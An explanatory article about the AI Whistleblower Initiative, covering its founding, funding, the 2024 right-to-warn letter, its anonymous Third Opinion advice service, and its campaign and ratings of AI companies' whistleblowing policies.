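# The AI Whistleblower Initiative (formerly OAISIS) and its support for insiders at AI companies

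## Origins, people, funding and the right-to-warn letter

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a small nonprofit project in Berlin. It supports insiders at frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, who have concerns about safety or misconduct and are unsure what to do. These insiders include current and former employees, contractors and outside testers. AIWI arranges independent advice for them, helps them find lawyers, presses companies to publish their internal whistleblowing rules, and lobbies for legal protection in the United States and the European Union. Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, both former technology entrepreneurs, lead the project, which was called OAISIS until July 2025.

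Koch and AIWI's own web pages are the main sources for the organization's early history. Its funding is better documented, because an older German charity holds AIWI's funds and publishes accounts.

### Three routes for a concern

In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a 2025 podcast interview, Koch described whistleblowing as an insider raising a concern or misconduct that they want put right, possibly bypassing their managers. Internal reporting goes to a more senior manager, a compliance office or the board. External reporting goes to a regulator or another authority, and public reporting goes to the press or the public at large. Edward Snowden, the contractor many people associate with whistleblowing, took the public route when he gave secret American intelligence files to journalists in 2013.

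*INSIDE AI #16* (2025), an edition of the AI Whistleblower Initiative's newsletter, quotes a figure from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays awards for tips that lead to successful enforcement. About 75% of the people who received an award in the 2021 fiscal year had first raised the matter within their company. The figure covers only award recipients, so it leaves out anyone who reported internally and never went to the SEC. Koch expects that most insiders at AI companies also report internally first, but gave no figures for them.

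Someone who raises a concern internally may not realise that they are whistleblowing. An employee might take a worry to their manager, who disagrees, and then to the next person up, and see this as ordinary work. If the manager responds with a bad performance review, that is already retaliation, which means any disadvantage imposed on a person for raising a concern.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast, says he faced this choice himself in late 2022, when he was an outside tester of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. By his account, he found the version with safety measures trivially easy to break, and his contacts at the company would not answer his questions. He did not think of going to a regulator, and doubts he would have done so anyway, because he could not see whom to approach. He considered going to the press but feared that coverage would only draw more investment into the AI race.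 After talking with friends in AI safety, he went to OpenAI's board. OpenAI then dropped him from the testing programme, saying he had spoken to outsiders. Labenz leaves open whether that was retaliation.

He had come to see the three routes as successive steps, each carrying more personal risk than the last. Koch agreed that most insiders see it that way, but added that the law does not always match, since EU law lets people go straight to the public in some circumstances, while US law hardly protects public disclosure.

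### From arms races to OAISIS

Koch came to whistleblowing through an interest in arms races. From 2016 he was a volunteer researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that has since closed, where he worked on differential technological development, the idea of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He then left the field, worked as a management consultant in Hong Kong and started a software business. He returned to the field because of ChatGPT. By mid-2023 he was asking governance researchers what would be useful to build, and two kinds of transparency stood out: whistleblowing and tracing who uses how much computing power.

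His original argument comes from game theory. Suppose two rival developers would each prefer to slow down and test carefully, provided the other did so too, and they face this choice with every new generation of models. Cooperation can last in a repeated game if each side can see what the other did in the last round and respond to it. If neither can see, either company can make a safety promise and break it without consequence, and each has reason to fear that it alone is keeping its word. Safety promises are easier to believe if employees can safely report violations.

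The argument holds only if the report, or at least its consequences, reaches the rival. If a company quietly fixes a problem that an insider raises internally, its models may become safer but competitors may learn nothing, and most insiders seem to try the internal route first. AIWI's newsletter relayed a second difficulty in July 2025, when it summarised a study of how states might verify international AI agreements. The study treats whistleblower programmes as one possible method, with the weakness that the party under scrutiny can conceal violations, intimidate its staff or control what they get to know. The case for helping individual insiders depends only on the premise that they see problems early and take a personal risk in reporting them.

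In 2023 Koch thought the idea might be ahead of its time. He decided to speed up after the turmoil at OpenAI that November, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company took him back within days. A proper research phase began in early 2024. According to the podcast's notes, it included conversations with over 100 governance researchers and insiders. When Labenz spoke of a hundred insiders, Koch corrected him, saying it was 170 governance researchers "and some insiders as well".

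The public launch came on 12 December 2024 with OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024), a press release for the group's first service. Third Opinion lets insiders put questions to independent experts anonymously and without sharing confidential information. The release listed Koch and Nebl as co-founders, and OAISIS cited "a year of research" for its finding that insiders lacked a neutral place to take their doubts.

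On 25 July 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) announced on Bluesky that "OAISIS is now AIWI" and that its work and values would stay the same. Five days later it launched Publish Your Policies, a campaign to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

Accounts of the founding date differ by about a year. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) dates its founding to early 2024 on its *About AIWI* page. Rocket Drew of The Information, a technology news site, wrote in January 2026 that AIWI began "a year ago", which implies 2025 or the last weeks of 2024. The most likely explanation is that AIWI counts from the start of its research and Drew counts from the launch of Third Opinion, thirteen months before his article.

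### The right-to-warn letter

Between those two dates, whistleblowing at AI companies became a public issue. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, promising not to criticise the company, or lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), co-written by AIWI's founder, Koch, puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. After press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the provisions, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Drew reports that OpenAI has since removed the policy. Whistleblowers also asked the SEC to investigate. OpenAI later published its whistleblowing policy, a step that the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) linked to the scandal in the press release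 for its campaign.

On 4 June 2024 Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and ten others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and two came from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, and the other six, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign the letter's criticism of the industry under his own name. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

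Its reasoning starts from who knows what. AI companies hold a great deal of private information about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and they have only weak duties to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. While that lasts, the signatories argued, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, yet confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking to anyone except the companies themselves. Ordinary whistleblower law is of limited help because it centres on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet subject to regulation. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

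1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take risk-related concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise such concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
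4. It will not retaliate against those who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, and the signatories attached a concession to it. They agreed that people should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists, but that employees should remain free to go public until then. They did not define "adequate", so a company that trusts its own reporting process and an employee who does not would disagree about whether a particular disclosure was fair, and the letter includes no way to settle the dispute.

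Koch's group was several months into its research when the letter appeared. Neither Koch nor Nebl is among the named signatories. The letter's ties to AIWI came later, through individual people. William Saunders, a signatory and former OpenAI research engineer, endorsed OAISIS in the Third Opinion press release as a resource that could help lab employees "navigate the tough ethical challenges" of their work. Koch has said that his group developed Third Opinion with one of the 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers, without saying which one. The release does not present Saunders as a developer. Kokotajlo and Russell signed the Publish Your Policies campaign in 2025.

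Third Opinion's offer of access to independent experts also resembles the letter's second principle, which calls for an independent organisation with relevant expertise. But the signatories wanted companies to build a channel for insiders to report the substance of a concern. Third Opinion operates without the companies' cooperation and asks insiders to leave out confidential material.

### The people and the host

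AIWI's website lists ten people. Koch runs the project, and Nebl looks after technology and security. Kosmas Zittel, managing director of the host charity, is listed as a partner. Of the other seven, three are volunteers and four work on communications, operations, law and research, including one consultant and one legal fellow. The charity reported adding two paid staff to the AIWI team in 2025.

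Whistleblower-Netzwerk e.V., a German association founded in 2006, hosts the initiative. It had 100 members in mid-2024. Its all-volunteer team advises whistleblowers of every kind, and the association also campaigns on German and European law and helps run an international prize named after Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. The association wrote in its annual report and accounts, *Rechenschaftsbericht und Jahresabschluss 2024*, that it had set up OAISIS with experts from the start-up scene, at their initiative, and mentioned the right-to-warn letter as part of the background.

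AIWI calls itself an independent project "currently hosted" by the association. The arrangement was still in place in mid-2026. The association's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, updated on 1 July, lists AIWI as a project for which it receives earmarked money, and AIWI still directs European donors to the association's bank account.

Whistleblower-Netzwerk hosts AIWI, which gives the project charitable status and bookkeeping. According to the association's *Jahrestätigkeitsbericht 2025*, it took in €366,536 in 2025, about 72% of which was earmarked for AIWI. The project also accounted for 57% of the association's spending.

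### Money

The AI Whistleblower Initiative says on its *Support Us* page that it relies solely on donations, in ordinary currency or crypto. Its host's accounts support this, apart from €181 from merchandise.

| AIWI in the host's accounts, 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| National Philanthropic Trust (donor-advised fund) | €224,405 |
| Other donations earmarked for AIWI | €40,781 |
| Spending on staff | €62,514 |
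| Other spending | €97,468 |
| Held at the end of the year | €105,554 |

The reserve would cover about eight months of spending at the 2025 rate. The association recorded no income or spending for the project in 2024, and the bank account it had opened for OAISIS held €1.94 at the end of December. The research year and the launch must therefore have relied on unpaid work or money from elsewhere.

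The largest grant to OAISIS from a publicly named funder is $251,000 in general support, recommended in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) and payable to Whistleblower-Netzwerk. The money in that round came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund organises recommendations to donors and is "not a grantmaking entity" (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). Twelve evaluators, divided into three "tracks", each estimated how much good an extra dollar would do at every applicant. Tallinn chose how much to defer to each evaluator, and software turned those judgements into sums that he could still adjust. The Main Track recommended $197,000 for OAISIS and the Freedom Track $55,000, which add up to $252,000 rather than $251,000 because of rounding.

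The fund warned that some recommendations might never become grants. This one may have become a grant, since AIWI received about the right amount, €224,405, through the National Philanthropic Trust. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity from which the donor suggests grants, and it often keeps the donor's name out of the recipient's books. Here, neither the host's accounts nor the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), which lists the British arm of the trust as the source, names the donor. The donor could plausibly be Tallinn, but this is only a guess.

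Labenz was one of the six Main Track recommenders. He has said publicly that he supported AIWI with "modest personal donations", behind-the-scenes help with fundraising and some volunteer work over the six months before his interview with Koch. According to one participant in the fund's rounds, recommenders declare conflicts of interest at the start and the group votes on them. Anyone with a conflict may answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stays out of the discussion and cannot direct money to it. The 2025 announcement does not record whether Labenz declared a conflict over OAISIS or what he recommended for it. The Freedom Track, in which he did not sit, also recommended money for it.

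A bigger worry for AIWI is its dependence on one source, which supplied about 85% of its donations in 2025. Losing a grant has already hurt its host, Whistleblower-Netzwerk, which could not maintain staffing after lottery funding for its project on environmental whistleblowers ended in June 2025 and several applications for new money failed. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of suggestions for other donors, includes a further $300,000 for Whistleblower-Netzwerk if those donors add $15 million to the round, but nothing if they add $5 million. The fund planned to announce its 2026 recommendations over the autumn of that year. No 2026 grant to AIWI has come to light so far.

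## Third Opinion: independent advice before a disclosure

AIWI built Third Opinion for insiders who have seen something worrying but cannot tell how serious it is. Koch thinks it is fairly clear what an insider should do when a company is plainly breaking the law. The harder cases involve matters with little regulation or precedent, such as how a company uses its own models internally before release.

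An insider in that position needs a second opinion, but the obvious people to ask all have drawbacks. A manager may have a stake in the answer, and few colleagues may understand the problem. Confidentiality agreements rule out describing it to outsiders, and even contacting an outside expert could put the insider's job at risk. OAISIS described these obstacles in *Launching Third Opinion* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong that drew on conversations with over 50 people in the field. OAISIS added that many insiders do not want to harm their company and first want to know whether their concerns are justified.

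Third Opinion handles only questions, not disclosures. An insider who asks an expert which safety tests a company should publish reveals nothing confidential. If they add that their employer is hiding its results, they have made a disclosure and may have broken their contract without any law to protect them. Legal advice is different because a client can tell a lawyer confidential facts, and legal privilege generally keeps the conversation out of court. OAISIS answered "Not quite" to anyone who thought Third Opinion was a whistleblowing service, and AIWI tells experts on its *Third Opinion* page never to advise anyone to break a contract.

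Advice is most useful before an insider's first complaint. A journalist who covered the Snowden files wrote in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025) that whistleblowers usually come to the press last, and that almost all of them have already raised the matter informally and then failed with an official channel. By then they may have exposed themselves to retaliation. AIWI believes that most insiders seek support far too late.

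### What insiders told AIWI

The evidence that many insiders need such a service comes mainly from AIWI's own survey. AIWI made a separate link for each AI company and spread the links through its network, without collecting names or contact details. It later added an open call for responses, which was still running when Koch gave the first results on The Cognitive Revolution in August 2025:

- About half of respondents had low confidence in their ability to judge risks.
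- None was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.
- Over 90% could not name a single whistleblower support organisation.
- 55% worked at companies that say they have a whistleblowing policy, but did not know it existed.

Koch also described a senior member of a safety team who rated the difficulty of judging risks as an extremely high barrier to speaking up. More junior staff often rated it lower, though Koch warned that this difference might only reflect a small sample.

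He did not say how small the sample was, and no figure has come to light since. The percentages would fit a survey of eleven people, since six out of eleven is 55% and ten out of eleven is 91%. There may well have been more respondents, but in a sample that small even a unanimous answer is weak evidence. If a fifth of all insiders trusted the government to understand them, a random group of eleven would still include none of those people about one time in twelve.

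AIWI also did not choose its respondents at random. They chose to answer, and many heard about the survey through AIWI's contacts. People with a bad experience of raising concerns have more reason to take part, which would exaggerate the distrust. But people who know AIWI are more likely than their colleagues to have heard of support organisations, so the share of all insiders who cannot name one could be higher than 90%. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same problem. The survey is good evidence that some insiders face these difficulties, but it does not reliably measure how many do.

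AIWI has since developed a new version with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. AIWI invites employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take a five-minute core survey and an optional ten-minute extension. They can skip any question, including the one about their employer. To keep out impostors, AIWI includes industry trivia that only insiders should know and removes contradictory responses. It also monitors "metadata on survey completion", although it promises respondents on the same page that it collects no metadata. These checks help to confirm that respondents are insiders, but they don't show whether the respondents are typical of employees at these companies. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results have come to light so far.

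### From question to answer

An insider first opens AIWI's form in Tor Browser. Tor encrypts internet traffic in layers and sends it through a chain of relays, so that no single relay can link the user to the site they are visiting. The website does not receive the user's internet address, although their internet provider can usually see that they are using Tor. The form runs on GlobaLeaks, open-source software that newsrooms and nonprofits use to receive information anonymously, and AIWI hosts its own copy in Germany. Insiders do not give an email address, so they receive login details and have to keep checking for replies.

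AIWI illustrates the process with a fictional employee, Tom, whose company does not publish its model evaluations. Tom wonders whether that is acceptable for a company of its size, but does not want to reveal this to outsiders. He asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" AIWI offers him an anonymous call, which he joins with his camera off and without giving his name. Together they reword his question so that experts can answer in more detail: what should a lab consider when deciding whether to publish, when should it hold back, and what have leading labs done publicly? The new wording reveals nothing about Tom's employer, and he can compare the answers with what he knows.

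Tom and AIWI then choose the experts. He suggests two researchers whose work he knows, and AIWI suggests a third. AIWI has no standing panel and recruits experts for each question. It asks insiders what type of organisation they work for to avoid experts with a conflict of interest. The experts must agree to confidentiality terms before they see the question. By default the insider does not learn the experts' names, but the insider can refuse to let anyone unnamed see the question. Experts may use what they learn in their own research as long as they do not reveal where the idea came from.

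AIWI passes the answers back through the form and relays any follow-up questions. Tom waits about three weeks. If time allows and everyone agrees, AIWI can also run a Delphi round, in which experts typically see each other's answers anonymously and may revise their own. The service is free, the insider can stop at any point, and AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity. Tom uses the advice to argue for a policy change within his team, so he doesn't take his concern outside the company.

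If the insider is still worried, AIWI helps them find a lawyer who will work for free. Where the law allows, it also introduces the lawyer to the experts who answered the original question. Privilege can cover experts whom a lawyer brings in, so the insider may then be able to discuss the confidential facts with them. The introduction is also meant to address a complaint Koch hears from insiders, who doubt that a lawyer would understand a technical problem.

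### Lawyers, money and digital safety

Insiders can also go straight to this later stage. AIWI's *Contact Hub* lists seven support organisations and describes the countries they cover, the cases they take and what they charge. Most charge nothing. The Government Accountability Project, an American group, offers greatly reduced rates and some free help, while Whistleblower Aid takes a small share of any award from the SEC. AIWI stresses that none of them will require a client to make a disclosure.

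One of them, Psst.org, helps people who have incomplete information or fear acting alone. They can leave what they know in its encrypted "safe", and Psst.org looks for similar reports from others so that they can come forward together. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, described this as a way around the problem of having to go first.

AIWI will help insiders choose between the organisations but asks them not to describe their concern when they ask for this help. Conversations with AIWI are not legally privileged, so they could be disclosed in later court proceedings.

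Legal fees in retaliation cases commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000, according to AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* page, which lists three funds that may help. AIWI controls none of them, and each decides case by case whom to support and how much to pay. LASST specialises in AI safety and pays only legal costs, and only for issues in the United States. Psst.org and The Signals Network work globally and can also help with security, mental health care and living expenses during proceedings. All three offer free, privileged legal advice before a disclosure.

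AIWI's *The AI insider's OpSec & Privacy Toolkit* is a guide to operational security, which means keeping an adversary from learning what someone is doing. It starts with what the insider needs to protect and from whom. Much of its advice concerns ordinary habits, such as never using a work device, or a personal device that has also been used for work, and removing hidden data such as names and locations from files. AIWI offers preconfigured devices to people who need them, and Koch says it has supplied some to individuals at risk.

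### What would have changed for Nathan Labenz

Labenz has said that he would have used Third Opinion had it existed when he tested GPT-4 in 2022. He first told his story publicly on 22 November 2023, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, just after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. His *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023) gives the fullest account, including details relevant to judging the service.

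He spent two months on the tests, working 80 hours a week by his own count. About 30 people had joined the group, but only half were active. He thought GPT-4 was safe enough to release despite its weak safeguards. But he worried that its successors might not be, and he could not find out what conditions a model had to meet before launch.

On his friends' advice, he reached a board member, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Meanwhile, a fellow tester he had also consulted told OpenAI staff about their conversation. He was removed soon afterward, and staff told the board member not to trust him. She thanked him and said she would take the matter up internally.

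Labenz could have used Third Opinion to ask a general question of experts who had promised confidentiality, without mentioning OpenAI or its unreleased model. If he had also not discussed the matter with his fellow tester, OpenAI would have had no conversation to hold against him. Labenz thinks he might then still be on good terms with the company, but accepts that it might have removed him anyway for going over people's heads.

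The service could not have made OpenAI answer Labenz's questions or prepared the board member to assess his report. It might not have led him to her either. His friends recommended the board because they knew which company he meant and that a nonprofit board with several members committed to safety oversaw it. An expert who did not know the company's name could hardly have given the same advice. A lawyer could have, since Labenz would have been free to name OpenAI to a lawyer.

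He also did not know how well prepared OpenAI was. An outside expert could have told him what good preparation looks like, but not whether OpenAI was doing it. Weeks after his removal, OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model than GPT-4 and with safeguards that worked far better than those he had tested. Labenz concluded that the company had been better prepared than its silence had led him to believe.

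### Where anonymous advice runs out

His case also shows how easily a question might identify the person asking. In autumn 2022, a precise question about the safety testing of an unreleased model as strong as GPT-4 could have narrowed the source to about fifteen active testers. AIWI tells insiders to consider whether a knowledgeable colleague who read their question could work out who asked it. Its team checks the wording before any expert sees the question. AIWI also suggests that insiders disguise their writing style with a language model run on their own computer.

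But AIWI also asks for questions that are as specific as possible, because vague ones get generic answers. In a small field it can be hard to satisfy both requests. AIWI warns in its privacy guide that for whistleblowers "facts are their signature", and rewording a question does not hide who wrote it if only a few people could know enough to ask it.

The software is another possible weak point. An outside audit in June 2026 and reports from users identified 29 confirmed vulnerabilities in GlobaLeaks (2026). Two were high-severity and none was critical, but some affected the safeguards for whistleblowers' anonymity. The developers have fixed them all, but the fixes protect AIWI's users only if AIWI installs the updates. AIWI says it runs the latest version. A court could also order AIWI to hand over conversations it has not yet deleted, however secure the software is. OAISIS acknowledged this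 risk at launch and gave it as a reason to leave confidential information out.

Leaving it out also limits what an expert can judge. AIWI's solution is to ask the expert what the general standard is, instead of asking for a verdict on the specific case. For the OpenAI exit agreements, *Launching Third Opinion* suggests asking what non-disparagement terms are normal in Silicon Valley and which would be unacceptable or illegal. A departing employee could have compared the answer with their own contract without showing the contract to anyone.

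This works well when the insider understands the facts and only needs a standard to judge them by, but less well when they don't understand the facts. Koch gives the example of someone on an interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside a model, who finds a problem they can't explain. An expert would probably need to see the results, so this person may be better off finding a lawyer early and bringing the expert in under privilege. AIWI does not guarantee that it can find an expert for every question or that the expert will be right.

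There are no known public figures on how many questions Third Opinion has received, how many experts have answered, or how many insiders went on to consult a lawyer. Koch says AIWI is not aiming for a particular number of whistleblowers. He guesses that a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to notice the most serious problems, and that there may be only dozens of critical cases.

Labenz pointed out that if everything went well, nobody would ever need to call. A low number of requests could therefore mean that companies handle concerns well, or that insiders have not heard of the service or do not trust it. Still, an annual total would show whether anyone uses Third Opinion at all, and AIWI could publish one without keeping any conversations or revealing much about the people who asked.

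## Rating companies' whistleblowing policies

AIWI publishes no usage figures for Third Opinion, but it asks AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies first and then usage figures for their own reporting systems. An employee considering whether to rely on a company's policy needs to be able to read it, and to know whether its terms are good and whether the company follows them. A company can do well on one of these and badly on the others, and AIWI rates only how open companies are.

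### Levels 0, 1 and 2

AIWI sets out three levels of openness on its campaign page, *AI Companies*. At Level 0, a company says it has a policy, promises in general terms not to retaliate, and gives an email address or hotline, but outsiders learn nothing about what happens to a report.

At Level 1, which AIWI calls policy transparency, the company publishes its whistleblowing policy. Readers should be able to learn who it protects, what they may report, who investigates, how long that takes, how to appeal, and when they may go to an authority or the public. AIWI also looks for a statement that the policy gives individuals enforceable rights.

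Level 2, effectiveness transparency, requires evidence of how the system works in practice. A company might publish the number of reports it received and resolved, the share that were anonymous, the number of retaliation complaints, and how many whistleblowers later left. It might also survey employees on whether they know and trust the system, or publish the results of an outside audit. AIWI warns that a low number of reports is not necessarily a good sign.

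AIWI applies Level 1 loosely. It gave OpenAI's three-page policy of October 2024 a "Yes", although its reviewers found that the policy did not commit the company to giving whistleblowers any feedback and doubted that anyone could enforce its promises. A company seems to reach Level 1 by publishing its general policy, whatever its contents.

### The campaign

AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign on 30 July 2025 at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill. AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025) lists more than 30 backers, including Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, Transparency International and the National Whistleblower Center. By December the campaign had over 35. AIWI rated OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral. All six met Level 0, only OpenAI met Level 1, and none met Level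 2.

Like the right-to-warn signatories, AIWI argues that only insiders can see some of the risks at AI companies. It adds that if companies keep their whistleblowing policies secret, nobody can judge whether internal channels will deal with those risks. Publishing the policies would also help employees who don't know their own company's rules. One insider told AIWI that the company automatically notifies managers when someone takes its whistleblowing training. Employees could read a published policy at home without alerting a manager.

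AIWI also says that companies would lose nothing by publishing these policies, because they contain procedures, not trade secrets. ASML, Heineken and ABN Amro publish theirs. According to a 2024 study that AIWI cites, 54% of 70 Dutch companies publish statistics on whistleblowing cases, so even Level 2 is not unusual outside AI.

The evidence that publication improves a company's conduct is weaker. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This supports having a channel that people use, though a correlation can't show that the reports caused the difference. The study doesn't test whether publishing the policy leads more people to use the channel.

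One company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Koch told Transformer that AIWI had offered that company help before and after the launch. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it, and he said AIWI was comfortable with its own legal position. The Information also reported the letter without naming the sender. The company's account is not public.

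### How good are the policies on paper?

The most detailed ratings of the policies' quality come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. It grades AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits AIWI with supporting its research on whistleblowing policies, though the scores are the institute's own. Russell backs AIWI's campaign and also sits on the panel that grades companies for the index.

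The institute scores each company from 0 to 10 on 29 items in five groups: reporting channels, protection from retaliation, investigations, oversight of the system, and provisions specific to AI safety. It drew most items from ISO 37002 (the international standard for internal whistleblowing systems), guidelines by the International Chamber of Commerce, and the EU's whistleblowing directive. The overall score is the average of the five group averages. A company gets 0 on any item the institute has no information about.

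| Overall score out of 10 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.44 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.54 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.56 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.44 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.32 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral | not rated | not rated | 0.5 |

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 table, *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), gave the ISO standard itself a score of 8.35. That average excludes the AI group, which the standard does not cover. Without that group, OpenAI, the leader at the time, would have averaged about 3.4.

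By the winter edition of the *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), Google's score had more than tripled and Anthropic's had nearly doubled. Both companies had answered the institute's questions, though neither had published a whistleblowing policy since the previous edition. The institute published their replies in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Google, for example, said that it protects former employees, contractors and suppliers, and that staff can report breaches of its safety framework. Its score for the range of people protected rose from 3 to 10, and its average for AI provisions from 0.5 to 9. Because missing information counts as 0, a company can raise its score substantially by answering the questionnaire, without changing its rules. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it.

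Google had the highest score in winter 2025 although, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), it had no public policy. Google had pointed to its Code of Conduct, which lists reporting channels and forbids retaliation, but its detailed policies are internal. It got 2 out of 10 for accessibility, but that item makes up only a fortieth of the overall score, so secrecy lowered its score by just 0.2 points. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, gave Google's transparency about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress. He was probably thinking of the survey answers, which outsiders can read but can't check against the policies.

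Such a check can change a company's score, as it did for Anthropic. In winter 2025 Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 for protecting people who responsibly go to the media after other routes fail, having told the institute that its policy broadly protected external disclosure. In summer 2026 the institute scored Anthropic from a published policy and gave it 0 on that item. The published policy covers only one kind of concern, so Anthropic's internal rules may still include the protection, but nobody outside the company can tell whether they do.

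Small differences between the scores mean little, and the top three companies are effectively level. Google reported no changes for the 2026 edition, yet its score rose from 4.9 to 5.6. OpenAI's score for anonymous two-way communication with investigators fell from 10 to 0, although its current policy offers this. Restoring those points would raise its overall score from 5.4 to 5.6. The institute also gave Google 10 on all four AI items but printed their average as 9, and correcting this would put Google ahead of Anthropic at 5.8.

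These scores do not measure whether a company keeps its commitments. Meta's score rose from 2.2 to 4.7 after it answered the survey. During the same period, it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. An arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book and exposes her to a $50,000 fine for each breach. The Future of Life Institute tracks such cases separately and concluded that Meta's conduct undermines its reasonable score on paper.

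Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several members of its grading panel share its concerns. These views matter less for the whistleblowing table than for the index's broader grades, because readers can check most of the table's 29 items against the companies' documents and answers.

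### What Anthropic and OpenAI published

In December 2025, Anthropic became the second frontier company to publish a whistleblowing policy. It covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for managing the risks of its models. Employees can report anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports go to the executive responsible for the framework, who was Jared Kaplan at the time, and complaints about him go to Anthropic's president. Separate internal policies cover violations of the law and other misconduct.

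In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), AIWI welcomed the publication but wanted to know how the policies fit together, how far outside research partners are protected, and on what legal basis Anthropic considers internal reports protected. AIWI was most encouraged by Anthropic's promise to check compliance through monitoring and internal and external reviews. If Anthropic published the results, it could become the first AI company to reach Level 2.

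AIWI also praised Anthropic for acting without pressure from regulators or a scandal, though regulators had given at least some encouragement. California had passed SB 53, which protects AI whistleblowers, that September, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI mentions publishing the whistleblowing policy as an example of a healthy risk culture.

OpenAI replaced its three-page policy on 12 January 2026 with one of 13 pages. AIWI had already sent OpenAI's leadership a critique of the old version, written with help from outside experts, including the convenor of the ISO 37002 standard. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI found that the new text fully or partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. It highlighted three gains:

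- The compliance team now coordinates reports. AIWI had criticised the legal team's central role, since that team's first duty is to protect the company.
- AI safety concerns are a separate category, with examples such as breaches of OpenAI's safety framework and gaps in testing.
- OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within two business days and to give an update within 30 days. In cases such as retaliation or harassment, it may check on the person 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

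The deadlines are less useful to AI safety whistleblowers than they look. In OpenAI's published policy (2026), they apply only to misconduct, which includes breaking the law and intentionally violating the company's AI policies. For other safety concerns, OpenAI promises only to tell the employee when its review ends. In that review, the compliance team and relevant experts consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can refer the matter to senior leadership or a board committee, but OpenAI says the process is not a formal investigation. An employee who thinks a lawful launch decision is dangerous therefore has no deadline to rely on, even though that employee is closer to AIWI's typical case than someone reporting fraud. AIWI's assessment doesn't mention this gap.

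It does list other gaps. The policy has no appeal process, and it doesn't make clear whether employees could enforce the promise of no retaliation or how independent the compliance team is from executives. OpenAI's promise to ask for consent before revealing a whistleblower's identity appears only in the EU appendix. OpenAI also gives no performance figures for the system.

The policy lets employees contact an outside authority without telling OpenAI first, but gives them less freedom to go public. In a statement accompanying the policy, OpenAI (2026) said that revealing trade secrets remains forbidden except in protected disclosures, and cited national security as a reason.

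### How much credit belongs to AIWI?

AIWI discloses that OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the critique arrived. The critique therefore did not prompt the revision, though it could still have influenced the final text. The match with 8 of 13 recommendations is weak evidence of influence, because AIWI based its critique on international standards that any competent drafter might consult. OpenAI also had to take account of SB 53, which the new policy cites. AIWI may well have improved some details, but showing this would require a draft from before the critique or an acknowledgement from OpenAI.

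It is also hard to tell what led Anthropic to publish its whistleblowing policy. The company told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it expected to share more about the policy soon, and it published the policy a few months after AIWI's campaign began. But the institute had also called for publication that July, just before the campaign launched.

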